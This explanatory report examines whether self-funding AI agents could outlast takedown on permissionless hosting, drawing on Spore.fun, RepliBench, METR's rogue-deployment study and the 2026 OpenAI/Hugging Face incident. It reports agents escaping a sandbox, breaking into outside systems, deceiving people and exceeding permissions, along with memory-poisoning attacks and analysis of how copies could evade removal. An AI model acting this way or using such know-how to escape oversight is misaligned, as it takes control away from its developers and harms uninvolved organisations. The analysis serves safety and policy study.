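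Later in 2024, developers from Nous and Flashbots built an agent whose accounts nobody else could use. Software in an Intel trusted execution environment (TEE) took over an X account and the email account behind it, replaced both passwords with ones it generated, and blocked the usual ways of recovering the accounts. It also generated the key to an Ethereum wallet. The TEE's attestation included the X account's name, so outsiders could check that the published program had taken sole control. The agent then posted every 30 minutes.

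In the experiment, called "Setting Your Pet Rock Free", Nous and Flashbots found a way to prove who controls an account, as long as the trusted execution environment (TEE) is secure. But their agent still depended on people to keep it running. It ran on one machine, which the team could unplug at any time, and it got its text from a model through OpenRouter, an outside company that could have refused its requests or altered the replies. The software also released the passwords to the team after seven days.

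### Selling tokens to pay the rent

Spore.fun gave its agents a way to pay for their own servers. Marvin Tong and others at Phala launched it on 25 December 2024, and the first agent's token followed a day later. Earlier simulations of digital evolution ran in closed environments and eventually stopped producing anything new. Hu and Rong studied Spore.fun to see whether programs exposed to real markets and people would keep evolving.

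Each agent was a program built around a large language model, running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Phala's servers. It had its own wallet and X account. When it started, it created a meme coin (a token people buy mainly to speculate) on Pump.fun, a site for launching tokens on Solana. It used money from the launch to rent its server and promoted the token on X to attract more buyers.

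An agent could reproduce when its token's fully diluted valuation, which is the token's price multiplied by its total supply, reached $500,000. The original agent's token, SPORE, has a supply of one billion, so the threshold was a price of $0.0005. A few purchases at a higher price can raise the valuation of every token, so an agent could reach the threshold without raising $500,000.

A successful agent gave its child agents a copy of its settings with random changes, for example to how often they posted. An agent that did not reach the threshold in time, for example within 14 days, was supposed to shut down. Hu and Rong write that its remaining money went to a shared treasury, but the earlier *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) says that it went to the parent agent.

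Spore.fun's slogan was that only AI may create AI, but Chaffer and colleagues report that people who held the parent agent's token voted on what its children would be like.

### Fourteen agents, one survivor

Between January and April 2025, Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, 16,268 of them replies to other accounts. They traced the agents' tokens and wallets on Solana and interviewed two of the project's core developers for an hour each. Phala supplied some of the data. Anyone can read the blockchain records, but the explanations of why things went wrong come largely from the people who built the system.

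The original agent had two children, named Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six agents, then four, then one. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants had stopped. The original was still running, with a token valued at $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet.

The developers had not expected automated traders, known as snipers, to do so much damage. The price of a new token on Pump.fun rises as people buy it, so the earliest buyers pay least. Snipers watched the public wallets that would fund a child agent's launch and bought up the early supply in the same block that the token appeared. This left little for ordinary buyers and left the child without a working market for its token. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out "Generation 1", apparently meaning the first attempts to launch children, since the original agent survived.

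The developers responded by having the parent launch seven tokens and keep the one that snipers had affected least. This hurt legitimate buyers who had chosen one of the other six. In the next version, the agent launched tokens at random times, abandoned any with suspicious early purchases and announced a token's address only when the buying looked normal. The later generations depended on these defenses, which people had written, although Phala advertises Spore.fun as evolution "without human intervention".

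Other outsiders attacked the agents' memory. The software saved every reply and mention an agent received and used them when writing new posts. Trolls repeated an insult until an agent began repeating it too. A developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* described a similar attack, in which people filled an agent's feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. Such an attack could lead an agent to waste its money without anyone stealing its private key.

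Memory also made agents with the same code behave differently. When a developer proposed letting people contribute to the design of the next generation, Adam's posts rejected the idea and Eve's welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate histories on X and to randomness in the model's output, so nobody could have predicted which agent would refuse by inspecting the program before launch.

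SPORE has since lost almost all its value. It peaked at about 8.1 cents on 1 January 2025, when the whole supply was worth $81 million. In late November 2026 the supply was worth about $61,600, according to CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price*, and one day's trading volume was 7 cents. Even if the agent could keep all 7 cents, it could rent an RTX 4090 on Akash for only about 11 minutes.

A token can keep trading after its agent stops, so its price does not show whether the original agent is still running. Hu and Fangting described Spore.fun in the present tense in August 2026, but their evidence was the 2025 study, which Hu co-wrote.

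### Who could have ended Spore.fun

| Who | What they could do | What is known to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Phala and the project's developers | Stop any agent's server | They built a kill switch for failing agents |
| X | Suspend an account or limit its posts | It banned "inauthentic" accounts and behavior in April 2025 |
| Pump.fun | Refuse to launch or list a token | It continued to host launches through the fifth generation |
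| Snipers | Buy up a new token before anyone else | They ruined the first launches |
| Buyers | Lose interest | SPORE fell 99.92% from its peak |

Phala had the most direct control, because its staff created the project and it rented out the servers. A developer told Hu and colleagues that the kill switch made the server stop running an agent if the value of that agent's token fell for two weeks. Hu and Rong add that the developers could terminate any agent at will, despite the TEE.

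X could have cut an agent off from its buyers. It limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from accounts that post through its developer interface. An agent that lost its account could have kept running on its savings. At Akash's price for an H100, about $1,993 a month, $114,072 would last 57 months if the money kept its value. If the wallet had held only SPORE, the fall in SPORE's price since May 2025 would have left about $6,400, enough for three months. Selling that much SPORE would have lowered the price further.

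Phala, its host, wanted Spore.fun to succeed, and Phala's developers helped the agents when snipers attacked. An agent renting from a stranger could not expect that help. The experiment therefore did not test whether an unwilling host would evict an agent.

### What the builders told researchers

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying such agents and analyzed ten recorded talks and panels. They argue that an agent can run forever on permissionless infrastructure as long as it keeps paying, and that the person who launched it can no longer shut it down.

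Several interviewees described much more dependence on people and companies. One said that even these supposedly decentralized agents deal with the public on centralized platforms. Another said that most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access" (an API lets a program use another company's service). One developer's agent had become associated with a token that someone else launched. The developer accepted legal responsibility for the agent because the developer's team controlled whether it kept running.

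It is also hard to verify that a kill switch has worked, because switching off a server shows only that the copy on that server has stopped. One interviewee said it would be very hard to prove that an agent had shut down for good and would not restart elsewhere.

The sample had only 13 participants, some of whom the researchers found through other participants. Five worked for providers of decentralized infrastructure or cloud services, which would benefit if more people deployed agents this way. These five had little reason to exaggerate how easily someone could stop an agent, so their remarks about dependence are more convincing.

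### How a program pays another program

An agent that pays its own costs needs to buy many small services without a person entering card details each time. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol for this purpose. It is named after the error code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but websites had hardly used.

Suppose an agent asks a server for a weather forecast that costs one cent. The server replies with code 402, the price, the tokens it accepts and the wallet to pay. The agent's software signs a payment and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server checks the payment itself or has an intermediary called a facilitator check it. The facilitator can also submit the payment to the blockchain. The server then returns the forecast. The agent needs no account with the seller and no credit card.

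The seller can still turn down a wallet, the facilitator can decline to process its payments, and the company that issues a stablecoin can freeze its balance. An agent could also use x402 to pay for computing only if the provider accepted x402 payments.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* rejects the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because programs can also use ordinary payment systems. According to the survey, the main advantage of blockchain payments is less dependence on a central company, which benefits people as much as agents.

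An agent also needs some reason to trust a stranger before paying it. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, lets agents register an identity and collect public feedback from customers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined the registrations on three blockchains and found that most never became active agents. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no link to a description of the agent, compared with 37% on Base and 9% on BNB Smart Chain. The number of registered agents is therefore a poor guide to how many are working or earning money.

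### Sigil Wen's automatons

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Sigil Wen announced Automaton in a post reproduced by Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication. Wen called it the first AI that earns its existence, improves itself and replicates without a human. The program runs continuously and pays for its server and model with stablecoins. In the project's description, Wen defines an automaton as an agent that needs no human operator and "stops existing" if it cannot pay.

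Automatons rent their machines from Conway Cloud, a service that Wen also runs. Wen bought more servers for the service, according to an update to the project's description. An agent there may have no human operator of its own, but Wen could stop every agent on the service by shutting the service down. The automaton program is open source, so someone could adapt it to run elsewhere.

TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, reports that thousands of agents were already running and using up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. They were trying to earn money by betting on prediction markets and selling online software. How fast they used credits doesn't show how much they earned. An agent that spent $1,000 every ten minutes would need $144,000 a day to keep running.

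*Surviving as an AI Agent*, posted on the programming site DEV Community under the name Fortune Cat, is a rare account from a user of Conway Cloud. It is presented as the work of an agent that had run on the service for more than 230 hours. The agent had about $7.61 in credits left, so it was close to running out of money, but the balance doesn't show how much of its spending it had covered with its own earnings.

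*Toward Web 4.0*, a review published in May 2026, classifies agents by how independently they act and how others establish trust in them. Agents that fund their own operations through blockchain revenue are among its least populated categories. The review treats them as an opportunity for future work, which is consistent with the lack of evidence that any had become self-supporting.

### What agents have earned

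The clearest account of an agent's income is *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post on the blog samiopenlife. The blog is presented as the work of an AI agent with a budget of $30 a day. In terms of the inequality that Qu and colleagues use, the agent's revenue would have had to rise 47-fold to match its spending.

Enterprise DNA's news item *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a different impression of what appears to be the same agent. It reports that a Japanese research project gave six agents $600 each and no instructions. Five ran out of money, while the sixth, Sami, was still running five months later and supporting itself as a freelancer would.

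If Sami is the agent behind the blog, the two accounts are inconsistent. At $30 a day, $600 would last 20 days, and the $50 it earned would add less than two more. Someone must have paid most of its bills for it to run for 79 days. According to the blog, the agent's work depends on its budget continuing. The blog also includes an appeal to readers to support it by buying a $5 booklet.

build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have stopped running on its platform. Each agent starts with a deposit and stops when the money runs out, though the platform marks some as "user killed", meaning that a person ended them first. One agent completed 653 work cycles before it stopped and another only seven. Because the list leaves out agents that are still running, it cannot show what share survive.

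Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked with its partner Andon Labs to test an agent running a small shop. In the first phase, the agent sold some goods, including tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, revised the agent's instructions and gave it better tools. An agent with no owner would have nobody to revise its instructions or replace a failing model. Models have improved a great deal since these trials, so the early losses are weak evidence of what an agent could earn in late 2026.

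### Moving to a new host

Even a profitable agent would need to find another machine if it were evicted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the skills this requires with RepliBench, a set of tasks published in 2025. The tasks cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, copying the agent to a new machine and keeping it running there.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The five strongest models AISI tested in the third quarter of 2025 did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and keep access to it.

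The tasks included passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. An agent that already had cryptocurrency could avoid the identity check by renting from a permissionless market such as Akash. It would still have to get its software working on the new machine and keep it there, and those steps were harder for the models.

A move also requires several steps to succeed in a row. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time (0.6^4). Retrying a failed step would improve its chances, as long as a copy was still running and had money. AISI considered success in real conditions unlikely at the time, and had no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves spontaneously.

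Newer models are much better at the copying step. Live in the Future reports that in a May 2026 test by Palisade Research, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there in 81% of attempts, compared with about 6% for an Anthropic model a year earlier.

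## The dispute over whether permissionless hosting helps rogue AI survive

A model that can copy itself to another machine still has to keep the copy running, which depends on its income and on how quickly people find and remove the copy. Some researchers expect agents to spread across many hosts faster than people can remove them. But permissionless hosts might not help much, because an agent could find more computing power elsewhere and because the agents tested so far made mistakes that could get them caught on any host.

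The dispute is mostly about rogue agents, which act against the wishes of the people who developed or launched them. AI policy writer Dean Ball distinguishes rogue agents from ownerless ones in *On the loose* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. An ownerless agent might do honest work for years, and a rogue agent might never leave its developer's computers.

### Four levels of independence

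Qu and colleagues describe four levels between an ordinary agent and one that nobody can easily stop.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with accounts, computers and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
| 2 | Control its own funds and earn at least what it spends | Its host shuts down the machine |
| 3 | Start copies on other hosts and give them its keys and memory | People remove copies faster than it makes them |
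| 4 | Also change its own code and methods when platforms or markets change | No single party can |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected income covers its costs. For Level 3, Qu and colleagues add a condition about copies:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which new working copies start, and the right side is the rate at which others remove them.

Permissionless hosting matters most at Level 3. An ordinary cloud company may ask for identification whenever an agent opens an account, while Akash does not. But Qu and colleagues don't assume agents would use permissionless networks. Their examples include ordinary companies that accept cryptocurrency, such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many models.

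They also reject the argument that cloud companies and governments would prevent such agents, replying that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries. They accept that agents currently struggle to earn enough, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time. They add that even a few such agents could do a lot of harm, as early botnets did.

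These replies make a good case that such an agent could exist, but leave open how many there would be and how long they would last. Qu and colleagues also expect the early agents to share their income with their developers, through a common wallet or by passing on some of their profits. A developer with access to a common wallet could empty it, so someone would probably still profit from the first self-funding agents and be able to interfere with them.

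Ball goes further and calls agents without owners inevitable, and expects groups of them to combine models from different developers and spread over dozens of cloud companies. Ball has also met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release such agents. An agent released this way would not have to escape from anyone, and closer supervision at AI companies would not prevent its release.

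### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing model weights, looking for material that would help them pass the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models independently carrying out a complete attack on an uninvolved organization. An outside investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

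Ball describes the agents as rogue but not sovereign because their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout. The agents did not copy the weights or try to rent replacement computers, and somebody could have unplugged the machines as a last resort.

However, OpenAI could stop the agents only after someone noticed them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, during earlier training. One team saw signs of it that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was. The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, 54 days after the first access. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs and later quarantined the weights of the main model involved.

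The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but it could not stop them from running at OpenAI, where they spent the next six days breaking further into the company's systems. Similarly, a victim of an agent on rented machines would be unable to stop the agent from running until the victim found the provider and persuaded it to act.

The published reports describe the agents using ordinary online services and other people's accounts, not permissionless networks. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says the agents moved the systems coordinating the attack from one online service to another to keep it going. The incident is good evidence that agents can exploit ordinary infrastructure, but not direct evidence that permissionless hosting would have helped them.

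Akash would have had trouble supporting all 1,200 agents. Bollinger and colleagues estimated that a very active agent would cost $75 a day, so 1,200 would cost $90,000 a day, about 18 times what all of Akash's customers spent in May 2026. OpenAI's agents did not have to pay their own costs, which were probably higher than that estimate because the agents driving the incident used unusually large amounts of reasoning.

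The agents in the incident also had an owner that could be sued. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley proposed making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. That rule could apply to the developer of a rogue agent, but would be harder to apply to someone who had anonymously launched an open-weight model.

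### Whether an agent could pay its way

Part of the evidence that agents can't yet support themselves is out of date. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects well enough for a client. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in 2025, but Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

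The difference matters because an agent has to pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. If a client pays only for acceptable work, the agent breaks even when:

cost per attempt = success rate × price of the job

For a $200 job, an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time can spend only $5 per attempt. At 41.3%, it can spend $82.60.

Claude Fable 5.2 is a closed model, though, so Anthropic could cut off an agent that used it. The same announcement gives about 21% for two other closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With gaps that wide among leading models, an open-weight model only three months behind on general benchmarks could still be much worse at freelance work.

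The index also supplies the projects, whereas an agent on its own would have to find clients, win their trust and get paid. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days online and instructions to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of its four runs. Four days is a short time to start a business, and newer models may do better, but success on the index does not prove that an agent could find steady work.

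Crime might pay an agent better than legal work. Ball expects many ownerless agents to commit crimes or help others do so, because competition would drive down the price of legal online work. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent rewarded for revenue could drift into fraud or spam even if its developer intended something harmless. But victims of crime complain to hosts and the police. An agent might therefore meet the income condition by breaking the law, then fail the copying condition because providers kept evicting it.

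### Other places an agent could run

An agent could avoid an identity check without using Akash. Some ordinary hosting companies accept cryptocurrency and ask for little information. A person could lend or sell the agent an account, or the agent could steal one. These options may also be cheaper, since Akash does not always have the lowest price for a GPU.

Hacked machines far outnumber Akash's few hundred GPUs. The Glupteba botnet alone had more than a million. Most hacked home devices are far too weak to run a large language model, though a TV box could relay an agent's messages or store part of its backup.

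An agent could steal time on a data-center server, but would find it hard to keep doing so. A server with eight H100s rents for about $524 a day at Akash's price, so its owner would have a good reason to find out why it was busy but earning nothing. A provider on a permissionless market would have no such reason, because the agent would be paying the rent.

Permissionless hosting would therefore be most useful to an agent that could pay, did nothing to attract complaints and had no person to open an account for it. Such an agent would be less alarming than one that robbed people, although a rogue agent might behave well for months while it saved money. For an agent already willing to steal accounts and break into servers, a market like Akash would be a minor additional option.

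### What METR found inside four companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied how long rogue agents could last inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. It concludes that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

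According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. They could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as success was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

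An agent would have those weaknesses on any host. But the companies' ability to shut down a deployment does not extend to a permissionless network. An AI company owns its machines, keeps records of who uses them and can order its staff to search them all. On Akash, each provider controls only its own machines, and nobody can order every provider to look for a particular agent.

A rogue agent also benefits from working inside a company, where somebody else has already installed the model and is paying for the processors. To move outside, an agent based on an open-weight model could download the weights, but one based on a closed model would first have to copy them out of the company. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people must approve access to the weights, according to 80,000 Hours.

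METR's assessment also described the models of early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It planned a similar study for late in the year. Participating companies could withdraw without explanation and redact private information, so the assessment was not a full audit. The Hugging Face incident came four months later and shows agents working together for longer than the word "small" might suggest, although OpenAI shut them down once it began looking.

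Another question is why an agent would try to survive. METR found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish a hard task, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, which may be why they never tried to rent machines of their own. Ball argues that an agent with any sufficiently long-term goal could have reason to protect its money, computers and copies, since it could not reach the goal without them. A person who deliberately launched an agent could also tell it to stay running.

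### Ten hosts and one shared supplier

A simple calculation shows how much an agent would gain from having many hosts. The rates are invented, because nobody has measured how often providers evict agents.

Suppose an agent has copies on ten hosts, and each host has a 10% chance of evicting its copy in any given week. If the hosts decide independently, the chance that all ten evict in the same week is:

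0.1^10 = 1 in 10 billion

If the agent replaces every lost copy before the next week begins, it will almost certainly survive the year.

Most of that safety comes from replacing lost copies. Without replacements, each copy has only a 0.4% chance of lasting 52 weeks (0.9^52), and there is about a 4% chance that at least one of the ten lasts that long. To maintain ten copies, the agent has to start one new copy a week on average, which requires enough money to rent a machine and a provider that has one free. For a large model, the limited supply of GPUs could prevent that even if no provider objected.

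An agent that meets Qu and colleagues' condition by a small margin could still die out through bad luck. If copies appear and disappear at random, at constant rates per copy, the chance that a group of n copies eventually dies out is:

(λ_takedown ÷ λ_spawn)^n

If each copy of an agent starts new copies at an average rate of 0.12 a week and is removed at a rate of 0.10 a week, an agent that starts with one copy has an 83% chance of dying out. Starting with ten copies lowers that chance to 16%. An agent is therefore most vulnerable, and easiest to stop, early on, when it has few copies.

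Now suppose that all ten copies depend on one service, which has a 5% chance each week of failing or refusing them permanently. Even if no host ever evicts a copy, the chance that the agent lasts a year is:

0.95^52 ≈ 7%

Adding a second, independent supplier would raise the agent's chance of surviving the year to 88%, if the agent needs only one of the two and can replace a lost one within a week. Adding another 90 hosts would not improve its chance.

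Even fairly reliable services become a serious risk when an agent needs several of them. If an agent needed four services, and each had a 1% chance of failing permanently in any week, the agent would have only a 12% chance of lasting a year.

### What the copies would have in common

An agent can change hosts easily compared with some of the other things its copies rely on.

| Shared dependency | Who could stop every copy | An alternative | What the agent would give up |
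|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | The issuer, by freezing the wallet | Holding bitcoin or ether | A steady value |
| Exchange | The company running it, by refusing the wallet | A smart contract that swaps tokens | Direct access to bank money |
| Internet connection | A provider or data center serving all the hosts | Hosts on separate networks | Some otherwise suitable hosts |
| Closed model | The model's developer | An open-weight model | Some ability, and money for GPUs |
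| Blockchain access | An RPC provider | A second RPC provider | Very little |
| One wallet for all copies | Anyone who gets its private key | A wallet for each copy | The ability to pool money easily |

Qu and colleagues write that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the blockchain's protocol. That is true of a wallet holding bitcoin or ether, but the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze those coins in any wallet, so the holder cannot move them even with the private key. In November 2023 Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, froze about $225 million in wallets that it linked to a human trafficking and fraud group. Circle froze about $75,000 of its stablecoin, USDC, after the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022.

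An issuer would first have to learn which wallet belonged to the agent. A wallet that appears in a public attestation or takes payments from many customers would be easy to identify. The agent could move its savings into ether, but if ether's price then fell 30%, savings that had covered 30 days' rent would cover only 21.

A closed model could be an even more serious dependency. If ten copies of an agent on ten hosts all used the model through one account, its developer could stop them all by closing that account. Separate accounts would help only if the developer failed to notice that they belonged to the same agent.

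Every copy also relies on cryptography to protect its wallet and connections. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that protect cryptocurrency wallets.

### Identity, blocklists and checks on large rentals

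Ball opposes a complete ban on ownerless agents because it would shut them out of legal work and push them toward crime. Ball instead proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier that would lead to the person responsible for it, if there was one. An agent with no responsible person could still trade, but if it committed crimes, others could blacklist it and freeze its assets.

A criminal agent would have every reason to give a false identifier or none. Identifiers would work only if hosts, websites and payment companies refused agents without a valid one, and a permissionless market has no step at which to check for one. It would also be hard to decide whether each running copy of a model should have its own identifier, since a blacklisted agent could then start another copy, or whether all copies should share one, in which case an honest agent could lose its income because another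 copy committed a crime. Ball suggests that a shared identifier might encourage agents that develop new models to make them better behaved, but it would be a harsh rule for an open-weight model that thousands of people had modified.

People would need identifiers too, so that others could connect an agent to its user. Ball wants to preserve anonymous speech and thinks a system led by the US government would probably fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes. Covino and colleagues' narrower proposal covers agents that deal with critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Their proposal would be easier to enforce, because a grid operator can refuse any program it doesn't recognize, but it would do little to stop an agent from renting a GPU.

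Covino and colleagues also propose an exchange through which major model and cloud companies would detect and disrupt agents that attack computers. This could spare victims from having to persuade one host after another, but an agent evicted by the large companies could move to small providers that had not joined. Akash's planned database for providers might fill some of that gap, though few IPFS operators enforced a similar list when doing so was optional. Shared lists also spread mistakes, as when Verizon blocked eth.limo because of a wrong entry in a security company's data.

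A blocklist also depends on people reporting incidents. According to Booth, laws in California and New York require AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident voluntarily. If another company did not disclose an escaped agent, hosts would not know what to look for.

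Checking customers who rent large amounts of computing power would not require anyone to recognize the agent. Ball suggests that nobody should be able to open an anonymous account with access to large-scale computing at a company such as AWS. In finance, people evade similar limits by splitting a large transaction into small ones. An agent running a large model would find this harder, because splitting the model across eight GPUs, each rented from a different distant provider, would make it very slow.

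Such a rule would still affect many lawful customers, since a server with eight GPUs is ordinary equipment for an AI start-up. A person could pass the check and then hand the machine to an agent. Providers in countries without the rule could keep renting to anonymous customers, and a government might struggle to enforce it against small providers on a permissionless market.

The check would also miss any model small enough to run on one gaming card, because an agent running a 30-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090 would look like any other customer renting a single GPU. If models of that size became good enough to earn the cost of their own hosting, regulators would have to lower the threshold until it covered hobbyists and students, or accept that the rule would miss the agents it was meant to catch.
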